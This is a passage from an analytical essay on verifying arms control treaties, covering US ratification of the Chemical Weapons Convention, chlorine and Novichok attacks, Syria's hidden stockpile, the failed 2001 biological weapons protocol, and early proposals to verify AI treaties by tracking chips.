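Two of the Senate's conditions affected inspections directly. Condition 18 required the president to certify that no sample taken in the United States would leave the country for analysis. Condition 28 required a search warrant when a company refused to admit inspectors. For a challenge inspection, it had to be a criminal warrant supported by probable cause.

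It is unclear who wanted the ban on exporting samples. In the Stimson collection, Krepon attributes it mainly to the White House, which offered it before Republicans had insisted on it, while Smithson writes that Senate staff demanded it to protect business and military secrets. Either way, it was poor protection against espionage. Kearns had told the committee that keeping samples in the country was "not the answer", because corrupt governments would find covert ways to obtain them. Someone using Bailey's disguised pen could evade the ban just as easily, so it restricts only honest inspectors.

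Congress put these limits into law in October 1998, in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act. The Act bans the export of samples and sets rules for warrants. It goes further than the conditions by letting the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, even a challenge inspection, which the treaty gives countries no right to refuse.

Waiting for the law also delayed inspections. American companies did not file their first declarations until 2000, so for about three years the OPCW could not routinely inspect commercial plants in the country with the world's largest chemical industry, although it was already visiting plants elsewhere.

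The sample ban matters when analysis at the site is inconclusive, because any outside laboratory that then tests the sample must be in the United States. If the United States were under suspicion, other governments might not trust a result that cleared it. Krepon and colleagues were more worried that other countries would follow the American example. They expected China, Russia and Iran to do so, which would seriously handicap inspectors in the countries that most concerned Washington.

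That was a forecast made in 1997, and the ban has probably made little difference to routine inspections, in which inspectors seldom take samples. A challenge inspection would really test the ban, the warrants and the president's right to refuse, but no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The limits have therefore done harm mainly by weakening the threat of a challenge inspection, because a government has less reason to fear one if it expects to be able to keep its samples at home or turn the inspectors away.

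Biden complained at the hearing that the treaty's critics wanted it both ways, calling it unconstitutional if inspectors did not need warrants and ineffective if they did. Bailey answered that both objections were true.

### What moved the votes

The manufacturers supported the treaty both in September 1996, when it failed, and in April 1997, when it passed, so their support alone cannot explain the change. By April 1997 the United States faced a deadline, and the trade limits would apply to it if it stayed out. Clinton was also campaigning personally, and the White House was willing to make concessions to get a vote.

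The White House secured a Senate vote on the treaty largely through concessions to Helms and to Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate. On 17 April, the day Lott announced the vote, Clinton approved a plan to merge the arms control agency and two others, wholly or partly, into the State Department, a reform that Helms had long wanted. The White House also agreed to submit changes to two other arms treaties for the Senate's approval, and to give Helms's committee a say over the payment of American debts to the United Nations. Clinton denied that there was any link to the treaty vote. Helms still voted against the treaty.

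Military support mattered more than business support to senators who judged the treaty as a question of national security. Chuck Hagel, a Republican on the committee, said at the hearing that national security would decide his vote and that commerce was much less important. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the treaty, and on 4 April the White House announced the support of 17 retired commanders, including Colin Powell. Former civilian officials were divided. James Baker, a former secretary of state, supported the treaty, but three former defence secretaries, James Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Caspar Weinberger, testified against it.

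Dole changed sides on 23 April, after the debate had begun, and said that the 28 conditions had met his main concerns. The next day Clinton promised Lott in a letter that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries abused its articles on assistance and trade. Lott then voted for the treaty. So the conditions that weakened inspections probably helped win the votes that brought the United States into the treaty.

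Krepon and colleagues give the chemical industry a narrower role. Its lobbyists told senators that companies could accept the treaty's rules and would be hurt if the United States stayed out. This kept opponents from frightening more Republicans into voting no. Business also helped indirectly through Business Executives for National Security, an association of company leaders that recruited many of the retired commanders who stood beside Clinton.

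Two days before the vote, the treaty had only 56 certain supporters. It received 74 votes and would have failed if eight of those senators had voted against it. Neither the support of the industry and the generals nor the bargain with the Republican leaders was enough alone, but with so small a margin, each of the three may have been necessary.

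## Chlorine, Novichok and Syria's undeclared weapons

The treaty's opponents told the Senate in 1997 that it would not stop a government that wanted to cheat. For 15 years, no State Party was known to have used chemical weapons, according to Caves and Carus (2022) in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*, so there was little evidence to test this claim. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons in its civil war. Attackers also used nerve agents to poison people in Malaysia, Britain and Russia.

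Governments have committed most of the known violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. A government that hides bombs in a depot or poisons an exile breaks the treaty, but the treaty's rules for factories were never likely to expose either act. Those rules fail if a thiodiglycol producer diverts part of its output and no inspector notices, or if the Schedules leave out a chemical that belongs on them.

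### Chlorine

Chlorine was an early weapon of the First World War, and it also makes much of the world's tap water safe to drink. Industry produces tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year. The negotiators could have put it on Schedule 3 beside phosgene because of its history as a weapon, but they left it off all three schedules, presumably because it has so many lawful users. Manufacturers usually use phosgene in the factory where they make it, whereas suppliers ship chlorine to waterworks and paper mills almost everywhere.

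Listing chlorine on Schedule 3 would have given the OPCW little information. The chlorine works would have reported output only as a broad range, and the waterworks, as users, would have reported nothing. A plant that makes only chlorine does not currently count as an "other chemical production facility", because chlorine is not a carbon compound, so the OPCW has no reason to visit it.

The Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted 349 chemical attacks in Syria between 2012 and 2019. It attributed almost all of them to Bashar al-Assad's government and a handful to the Islamic State group. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) notes that most of the attacks after 2013 used chlorine, which Syria could still buy because chlorine has legitimate uses. Each government attack after Syria joined the convention still violated it, because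 the general-purpose criterion bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the convention lists it.

If chlorine had been on Schedule 3, inspectors visiting a Syrian chlorine plant would have found it making chlorine, as declared. The weapons used little chlorine compared with what a country uses to treat its water, and someone could have diverted it at any point after it left the plant. The treaty's limits on exports to non-members would not have helped either, because Syria was a member from October 2013. Only an embargo could have kept chlorine out of the country, and it would have endangered the drinking water of the people under attack.

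The war in Ukraine suggests that a listing would have changed little. The US and several European governments accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, along with riot control agents. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, and farmers use it to kill pests in the soil. Riot control agents are legal for police work but not as a method of warfare. A letter to the US secretary of state, reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), cites almost 14,000 reported incidents since the invasion of 2022. Russia denies the accusations.

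The OPCW can only investigate such attacks afterwards. Its Fact-Finding Mission establishes whether a chemical attack took place in Syria, and a second team, which the member states created in 2018, names those responsible. Syria, Russia and a few other governments said that naming culprits went beyond the organisation's mandate. In 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty, a mild penalty for a government fighting for its survival.

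### Novichok

Novichok is a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret during the Cold War. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. A few months later Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after coming into contact with the same agent in a discarded perfume bottle. British prosecutors authorised charges against three members of Russian military intelligence. Russia denies involvement.

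No Novichok was on the Schedules at the time. The negotiators had listed the agents they knew about and could discuss openly, and Moscow had never acknowledged the Novichoks. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, described the programme in the Russian press in September 1992, just after the negotiators had finished the treaty's text, and published more in a book in 2008. Still, no government proposed listing the agents. Before the 2013 review conference, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported that it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. Governments that knew more probably had a reason to keep quiet, because other states and terrorists could learn what to make from a public list of new nerve agents.

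After Salisbury that secrecy no longer served much purpose. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October 2018, and Russia followed with its own proposal. Under the treaty's shortcut for technical changes like these, a change is adopted without a vote if the Executive Council recommends it and no member state objects within 90 days. If one objects, the change goes to the yearly conference of all member states, as happened here. The conference approved both proposals on 27 November 2019, adding Novichoks and another group of nerve agents, the carbamates, to Schedule 1. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

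The treaty's first amendment took about 13 months from proposal to adoption and another six to come into force. It came into force 27 months after the attack and more than 27 years after Mirzayanov's first article. Most of the delay after that article came from governments' unwillingness to raise the subject.

An earlier listing would probably not have saved Sturgess. The nerve agent VX has been on Schedule 1 from the start, yet assassins used it in Malaysia in February 2017 to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. North Korea is outside the treaty, but a member state planning a murder would not declare the poison either. A murder takes very little poison, and a state laboratory can make that much without using a commercial plant.

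The listing did close one gap. If a defence laboratory makes a Novichok to test gas masks, its government must now declare the work, which it previously did not have to do. OPCW inspectors and the laboratories that analyse their samples also concentrate on scheduled chemicals, as Costanzi explains.

In August 2020, ten weeks after the new lists took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found that the substance resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list.

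### Can fixed lists keep up?

Navalny's poison was only one of the omissions. According to Costanzi, the Schedules still lack some Novichoks and some precursors for Novichoks and carbamates. They list only one chemical that acts on the central nervous system, BZ, although many opioids also act on it and are highly toxic. They include few of the toxins that living organisms produce, and none of the substances that regulate the human body, which might also be made into weapons.

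Elsewhere the lists are too long. Some of the chemical families on them include compounds that worry nobody, but inspectors still have to check the plants that handle them. At the 2023 review conference the United States proposed lighter checks for the largest family, which includes flame retardants that textile plants use and that appear to be of no use in making nerve agents.

Costanzi wants the Convention's schedules to have more entries for whole families of chemicals in some places and narrower entries in others. A well-defined family covers relatives of a known agent before anyone makes them. But whoever defines it still has to guess which relatives matter, and the poison used on Navalny fell just outside the listed families.

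AI makes the guessing harder. Chemists now use it for retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a chemical they want to the ingredients and reactions that would produce it. An OPCW working group on AI delivered its final report in March 2026. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) records the group's concerns from the previous September, when it was working on its recommendations. The group was concerned that AI could find routes to a weapon that use no scheduled chemicals, and that some of the programs are free to use without registration, so nobody knows who is using them or for what.

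The factory rules are based on the assumption that anyone making a chemical weapon needs certain ingredients, such as thiodiglycol for mustard agent. If an AI program found a practical route that used only unlisted ingredients, the firms supplying them would not have to declare them by name, and the export rules would not apply. The weapon itself would still be banned, so AI threatens the checks much more than the prohibition.

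Someone who finds a route on a computer still has to make the agent. The working group thought the immediate risk was limited because automated laboratories were still largely confined to research and handling toxic chemicals required a lot of human skill. It also heard from On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American company that makes medicines in small modular units close to the patient. The company's software guides staff, including non-experts, through a synthesis step by step. Members discussed whether somebody could misuse such a system, and noted that designing the process still takes expertise. If small-scale production of this kind spreads, more of it will fall below the thresholds of 30 or 200 tonnes a year.

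The same tools could help the OPCW. The group suggested using retrosynthesis to look for unexpected routes before a cheat finds them, and AI to spot anomalies in monitoring data, though it warned that others could use AI to produce misleading data. It also discussed asking developers of chemical AI to watch for misuse and telling them about their obligations under the treaty. These measures would not speed up the diplomacy needed to list new chemicals. If a program found a dangerous new route tomorrow, the OPCW might learn of it within days, but at its 2019 pace it would need more than a year and a half to list the ingredients.

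That pace may also be optimistic. Russia and the Western countries could agree in 2019 because each side got its own proposal adopted. The last review conference to produce an agreed final document was in 2013, and the two since then, in 2018 and 2023, ended without one.

### What Syria kept back

Syria joined the Convention under threat of American air strikes. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin had hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed at least 1,200 people. Russia and the United States then negotiated a plan for Syria to give up its weapons, and Assad's government declared more than 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors. All of this declared stock had been destroyed by January 2016.

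Syria's declaration was false. The OPCW suspected this early on, and from 2014 it told governments that it could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete. A special team questioned Syrian officials about the gaps for years, but it could not find what was missing while the government that had hidden it stayed in power.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. Syria had declared 26 sites, but in March 2026 the Security Council heard that more than 100 other locations might have been involved, according to the United Nations. In early May an OPCW team began visiting the most important of these. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (AFP, 2026) reports that the team found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

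The sites were around Hama, Homs and Latakia, former strongholds of the Assad government. dpa/GNA's *OPCW finds dozens of undeclared chemical weapons at sites across Syria* (2026) adds that some of the weapons were the same types used at Ghouta in 2013 and at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The 2017 attacks came more than a year after Syria's declared stockpile was gone. Syrian state media said the authorities had detained 18 people, including senior officers, in connection with the old programme.

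In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) identifies as part of the undeclared stock. The experts wrote in their September letter that just over half of the weapons found had been destroyed by then, which implies a total of around 80. There may be many more. France told the Security Council in June that the finds were "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme.

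Russia's delegate complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself". But the new Syrian government, which has no interest in defending Assad, agrees with the inspectors. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the government had arranged 32 visits for them by June and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

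The OPCW deserves credit for never certifying Syria's declaration. Its inspectors could tell that the declaration was inconsistent, but for twelve years they could not find the bombs. Routine inspections of declared plants were no help in finding them. A challenge inspection could have gone to the undeclared sites, but nobody asked for one.

### The inspection nobody has requested

No State Party has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments rarely explain why they have not done something, so the reasons have to be inferred from the rules and from what governments did instead.

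A government that requests an inspection is publicly accusing another, and it suffers if the accusation turns out to be wrong. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land and can then keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours, although they may watch the exits. Once inside, they work under managed access. If they found an empty building, that would not prove the accused government innocent, but the government would certainly present it as proof.

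The accuser also has to specify the site to be inspected, and Syria had more than 100 possible locations. A government that can name the right building probably learned of it from a spy or an intercepted message, and the request might expose that source. It could also expect a retaliatory request, and few governments would want a rival to choose which of their military laboratories inspectors enter. The United States had even passed a law that allows the president to refuse an inspection.

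The Executive Council's power to block an inspection request was probably a minor obstacle, because blocking one takes 31 of 41 votes and Assad's allies never had close to that many. Russia's veto in the UN Security Council was a bigger problem. The treaty lets members refer a grave case to the Security Council after a successful inspection, but Russia, an ally of Assad, could block action there.

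Governments have also found less confrontational ways to get answers. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain invited the OPCW to identify the poison on British soil, which required no other country's permission, rather than ask for an inspection in Russia. In Syria, the special missions served some of the purposes of a challenge inspection without being called one. A challenge inspection during the civil war would in any case have relied on Assad's forces to keep the inspectors safe.

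Each year without a request for a challenge inspection makes the first request harder, because the government that makes it will seem to be taking an extraordinary step. The threat of an inspection may deter violations even if no one carries it out, but it evidently did not deter Syria, and a government that has watched members go almost thirty years without requesting one has little reason to fear it.

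### What the treaty has achieved

The strongest evidence for the treaty is that all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons its members declared have been destroyed. The United States destroyed its last chemical munition, a rocket filled with nerve agent, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

Costanzi argues that the Syrian war is a success for the treaty. In the Berlin institute's figures, 38 attacks killed 1,444 people before Syria joined and 311 attacks killed 517 people afterwards, so deaths per attack fell from 38 to fewer than two. The comparison depends heavily on the Ghouta attack, where estimates of the deaths run from 1,200 to more than 1,400. If 1,200 people died there, the other 37 early attacks killed an average of between six and seven people each. If 1,400 died, the average was about one, which is lower than for the later attacks. The figures therefore do not prove that attacks in general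 became less deadly, but they fit the narrower claim that giving up 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors made another Ghouta less likely, although Assad had kept some of the same rockets.

There seems to be no publicly documented case since 1997 of a declared industrial plant diverting scheduled chemicals to a weapons programme. This is encouraging, but diversion could have gone undetected or undisclosed, because inspectors rarely visit most plants or take samples, and their reports are confidential. The lack of known cases is at least consistent with how the known violators behaved. Assad's government used chlorine that nobody had to declare and bombs that it had hidden, and whoever made the Salisbury poison did not need a factory. The record doesn't show whether the industry rules closed off the easy route through commercial plants or whether these governments would never have taken it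 anyway.

### Unpaid bills

At their conference in November 2025, the member states agreed a budget that would restore industry inspections to 241 a year in 2027, which the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed. The United States voted for the budget, but by September 2026 it had not paid its $17 million share for that year, about a fifth of the total.

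Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, wrote the September letter urging Washington to pay, and 18 other experts signed it. They quoted the OPCW's financial advisers, who had warned that the organisation might have to cancel or postpone inspections, possibly from mid-August. Erath, who introduced the letter, thinks the funding problem comes from a general American scepticism about international organisations rather than from any quarrel over chemical weapons.

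The money had still not arrived in full by late November. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, according to Deutsch (2026) in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. At the exchange rate in that report, the American debt would account for about three-quarters of the gap. Dallafior told staff that the OPCW would pause operations in December to take stock, and the destruction of the bombs in Syria may have to stop too.

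The treaty is slow to penalize members that do not pay. A state loses its vote only when it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. Until then, the largest contributor can keep its vote while its debts reduce the number of inspections everywhere, including in countries it suspects of cheating.

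## The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons made from living organisms or the toxins they produce. Like the chemical treaty, it has a general-purpose criterion, so it covers any agent held without a peaceful justification. But it has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

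In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but the exchange is voluntary and patchy. In September 1994 they set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, to write a binding protocol. About 55 countries worked on it from 1995, using the Chemical Weapons Convention as their main model. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, four years after it had joined the chemical treaty, and the talks collapsed.

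Many of the same governments and some of the same business associations took part in both efforts. The technology, the companies affected and the politics in Washington were different, so the failure helps show which conditions the chemical treaty depended on.

### What the draft required

Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, issued a 210-page compromise text on 30 March 2001. According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, the text would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons with about 250 staff and the same three governing bodies as the OPCW.

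The chemical treaty uses quantities in kilograms and tonnes to decide which sites a state must declare, while the biological draft used the type of site and the work done there. A state would have declared every laboratory with the highest level of biological containment (sealed rooms and filtered air for the most dangerous germs). Laboratories one level down would have been declared only if they exceeded a certain size and did specified work, such as making vaccines. The state would also have summarised its biodefence programme (research into protection against germ weapons), though its smaller defence facilities were exempt. Facilities would have reported quantities only for certain agents held for biodefence, in ranges such as "10-50 grams".

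The draft protocol provided for three kinds of visit. Most would have been "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random. A "clarification visit", made with seven days' notice, would have followed an unresolved question about a declaration, and the Executive Council could have imposed one on an unwilling state. The third kind would have been at a state's invitation, for staff to help it with its paperwork. Separately, a state that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a particular facility, the equivalent of a challenge inspection.

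| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological draft of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for declaring a commercial site | Yearly quantity of a chemical | Containment level, size and type of work |
| Number of visits | 200 industry inspections in 2024 | At most 120 visits a year |
| Notice of a routine visit | 48 hours for Schedule 2, 120 hours for Schedule 3 | 14 days |
| Most routine visits to one site | Two a year | Three in five years |
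| Sampling on a routine visit | Allowed, but rare | No sampling kit in the normal equipment |
| Inspection after an accusation | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Goes ahead only if a majority of the Council vote for it |
| Protection of secrets | Managed access | Managed access, and the host may refuse samples even in an investigation of a facility |

The biological rules were weaker than the chemical ones on almost every point. Facilities would have had two weeks' notice, compared with two days for a thiodiglycol plant. A state that wanted a suspected facility investigated would have needed 26 votes in favour on a Council of 51. The rules on missing declarations were stronger. If the organisation's director-general thought a state had left out a site, he could have asked for the declaration, and a state that failed to submit its declarations could eventually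 have lost its vote.

### The drug companies' objections

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and the Biotechnology Industry Organization both supported ratifying the chemical treaty in 1997. The treaty placed little burden on their members. A large proportion of the roughly 140 American companies likely to face routine chemical inspections belonged to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Under a biological protocol, drug and biotechnology companies would have been the main businesses inspected.

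PhRMA supported annual declarations, as well as investigations when one state accused another of a violation. It objected to visits without an accusation, and wanted the rules to rest on due process and the presumption of innocence. It worried mainly that companies would lose trade secrets, suffer undeserved damage to their reputations and face expensive new regulation. EuropaBio, the European biotechnology association, also accepted that some monitoring was necessary but condemned routine inspections and off-site analysis of samples.

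The associations also argued that routine visits would not work. Industry officials told Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, that a company making a weapon could flush its equipment with bleach before the visitors arrived. When the United States circulated a paper on clarification visits, life-science associations complained in a letter that it did not state in the paper that these visits would replace random ones, so their members might face both.

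The point about bleach reflects a real difference between biology and chemistry. Chemical traces can survive in a plant for weeks, as Kathleen Bailey had told the Senate. But cleaning would also defeat the investigations that PhRMA supported, because the draft gave a state up to 108 hours to let investigators in. The associations probably preferred investigations partly because they would be so rare that most companies would never experience one.

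Tóth's text exempted plants that make drugs and antibiotics from random visits at least until the protocol's first review, due within five years of its entry into force. This concession removed much of the burden on industry, but it also left some of the world's best equipment for growing microbes outside the routine checks.

### Why Washington said no

Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, announced in Geneva on 25 July 2001 that the United States would not support the draft protocol "even with changes". The State Department published his speech in full in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001). Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a double rejection, of both the draft and further efforts to negotiate such an agreement.

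Mahley mainly argued that the chemical model did not suit biology. The direct precursors of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons companies make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Governments could therefore list those plants, and an unlisted one would look suspicious. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, which opened, closed and moved too often for any list to stay accurate.

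He called the result "twice-removed randomness" because states would declare an almost random selection of the relevant sites, and visitors would then see a random sample of those. The draft allowed at most seven random visits a year to any one country, or about one site in 700 for a country with 5,000 relevant sites. Most visits would also go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which Washington considered the least likely to cheat. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce accurate or complete information.

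Biodefence was a further difficulty because the United States had the largest programme of any country in the talks. Declaring all defensive work would expose sensitive research and presumably show an enemy which germs the United States could not yet protect against, but leaving some of it out could let another state hide a weapons programme in the exempt facilities. Mahley thought the draft had both problems.

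He made a similar case about companies. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is more efficient than its rivals. A company that wanted to protect such innocent-looking facts would have to hide a great deal, which might arouse suspicion. A competitor or hostile government could then make false allegations, and the company would suffer commercially before it could refute them.

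The speech also listed disputes that had little to do with inspections. Some governments wanted the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials, to end its controls for members of the protocol. One delegation had asked that week to remove the references to commercial secrets from the text. Mahley refused to trade existing export controls for a protocol, and doubted that the Senate would approve the draft in any case.

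### The supporters' reply

In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), the British academics Pearson, Dando and Sims answered Mahley's speech almost line by line. They had followed and supported the negotiations for years, so they were not neutral, but they could check his claims against the record.

They said that the draft aimed to list only the most relevant sites, and that nobody had proposed listing every site capable of making a weapon. Government surveys suggested that the most relevant sites were few: 30 to 50 in Canada, about 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. With 50 declared sites and seven visits a year, each site would be visited about once every seven years, not much less often than the OPCW returns to a Schedule 2 site.

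This is a good answer to the objection that the system was unmanageable, but a weaker one to the objection that it would not catch anyone. A government with a secret programme would choose a site that did not meet the criteria. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a state would be foolish to declare a drug plant doing weapons research, and that it could use the confidentiality rules to hide the relevant rooms.

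Pearson and colleagues also pointed out that the chemical treaty's thresholds make it less complete than Mahley had suggested. They added that the two treaties overlap. Saxitoxin, for example, is a toxin under the biological convention and a Schedule 1 chemical under the chemical one. The overlap shows that inspectors can check some biological agents under chemical rules, but saxitoxin, unlike germs, does not reproduce.

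The best argument from the protocol's supporters was that it should be judged by whether governments would know more with it than without it, rather than by Mahley's test of whether it could expose a determined cheat. Under the Biological Weapons Convention alone, a government that suspects another has only intelligence reports, the press and whatever the other side volunteers. The protocol would have given it compulsory declarations and a procedure for asking about gaps in them. James Leonard, a former American arms control negotiator, took much the same view before a House subcommittee two weeks before the rejection. He acknowledged the draft's imperfections but considered "our security enhanced by the completion of the protocol", according to the introduction to Mahley (2001), *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

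They also accused the United States of inconsistency. In 1994 it had proposed that the protocol be binding and include short-notice on-site measures. In July 1998 it had joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. It had then persuaded the negotiators to cover fewer biodefence and production facilities, and in 2001 it complained that the coverage was incomplete.

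### Weighing the explanations

One explanation for the different outcomes is that tonnage means little in biology. A single bacterium that divides every half hour would, with unlimited food, produce about 280 trillion cells in a day, weighing a few hundred grams. A laboratory can therefore start with a quantity too small to notice and grow what it needs. This makes quantity thresholds ineffective, and the negotiators replaced them with other criteria. It also defeats the materials balance that inspectors use for thiodiglycol. Inspectors learn almost nothing by confirming that a vaccine plant's stock of a germ matches its declaration, because someone could have taken a few drops and grown more elsewhere.

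A biological inspection could therefore reveal less than a chemical one. The biology made the protocol hard to write and easy to criticise, but it doesn't explain why the United States changed its position, because how bacteria grow was already well known when it agreed to the talks in 1994.

Wasil and colleagues, drawing lessons for AI agreements, attribute the rejection to trade secrets. A sample may be worth more in biotechnology than in bulk chemicals, since a competitor could grow a living production strain. But the draft let the host refuse samples, gave visitors no sampling kit for ordinary visits and exempted drug plants from random ones. Mahley complained mostly about what visitors would see and infer. Trade secrets clearly mattered to Washington, as they had in the chemical talks, but Mahley gave at least as much weight in his speech to biodefence and to the low chance of catching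 a cheat. An AI treaty that solved only the problem of trade secrets could still face the other two objections.

The drug industry also seems to have taken up the subject later than the chemical manufacturers, who had backed the chemical weapons treaty since 1978. The European Union held a seminar for the drug industry on the biological protocol in May 1998, ten months after the negotiators had started work on a full draft. But the mandate governments had given the negotiators, which Dando quotes, already required them to protect "sensitive commercial proprietary information".

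Involving drug companies earlier would probably have improved the protocol's details without changing the companies' interests. Chemical companies had a bad reputation to repair, whereas drug companies had a good one and feared that a visit from weapons inspectors would damage it. Drug companies also faced no equivalent of the threatened ban on trade with non-members, which had helped persuade American business to support the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The incentives to join that Brugger lists are technical cooperation, trade and help against attack.

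The change of president best explains the timing of the rejection and the refusal even to propose changes. Bill Clinton had told the United Nations in 1996 that the protocol should be finished by 1998. George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and ordered a review, which recommended rejection. An article published by the Arms Control Association blamed an administration "with a demonstrated antipathy to arms treaties". But the change of president does not fully explain the outcome, since American negotiators had also asked for weaker provisions under Clinton, and two-thirds of the Senate would still have had to agree.

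China and Iran were also obstacles. In the spring of 2001 they still insisted on basing the talks on the older draft, which contained many unresolved disputes, according to the Acronym Institute (2001). By late July, speakers representing more than 50 of the countries involved supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. That suggests a deal was within reach, though the quarrel over export controls might still have prevented one.

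The protocol probably failed when it did because of the new administration, but biology had made it easy to reject. The chemical treaty also required governments and companies to accept some risk to their secrets, but in return it provided for the verified destruction of large declared stockpiles and for factory inspections in which quantities were useful evidence. No state had declared a biological stockpile to destroy, and the protocol's visits were expected to produce little evidence, so even moderate risks to biodefence and business could seem too great to accept.

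### The talks since 2022

The convention's members did not negotiate on verification for two decades after the rejection. In 2022 they set up a working group to cover compliance and verification, along with six other topics, including scientific advice and national laws. They encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not agree on a final report in time.

The draft report would create two new bodies, one to review developments in science and technology and one to organise international cooperation and assistance. For verification, it would only set up another working group, open to all members, to discuss the subject. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress made, because no part of the text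 binds any state until every state accepts all of it.

Some of the remaining disputes were the same as in 2001. Importing countries still wanted to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries wanted to make those decisions themselves. The United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification measures. Iran and Russia had objected in earlier sessions, and any one country can block an agreement because the group works by consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

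In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a modest version, in which software would compare states' yearly reports with scientific papers, budgets and purchases, and people would follow up on anything odd. Because the system would not need access to laboratories, it would avoid the dispute over visits. But it would reveal more about countries that publish more, the same bias that Mahley complained of in 2001. Of the 113 countries that submitted yearly reports in 2025, 74 restricted access to theirs.

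The working group opened its tenth and last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining issues. In a video message that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to obtain, and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the delegates agree, their report will go to a review conference in 2027, but the members will still have agreed only to discuss verification, not to admit inspectors.

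## Proposed AI treaties that borrow from the chemical one

Quantities meant little in the biological talks because germs multiply, but AI has a quantity that is easier to count. Developers train an AI model by running a huge number of calculations on specialised chips until the model performs well. The total is the model's training compute, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic step. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, so several proposed treaties use it as the Chemical Weapons Convention uses tonnes, although how well it measures danger is disputed.

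An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have halted dangerous AI development worldwide. It drew principles from both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later, more detailed proposals also mix chemical and nuclear precedents.

### Counting chips

Inspectors can't sample a calculation as they can a chemical, so the proposed treaties rely on tracking the chips that perform it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs to produce them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on one of the proposed treaties, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories in the world make the central part of these chips. By comparison, the OPCW deals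 with some 5,500 declarable industrial sites.

A treaty could instead cover every large data centre, but this would include many unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used in data centres went to work other than AI. Some of those data centres run classified government networks, which any state would be reluctant to open to inspectors.

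Chips are easier to track in a materials balance than thiodiglycol, because each can carry a serial number and none can be diluted or partly siphoned off. But using a chip does not consume it. The same chip can run a translation service and later train a prohibited model, so inspectors have to know what it is doing as well as where it is.

### The Pause Button

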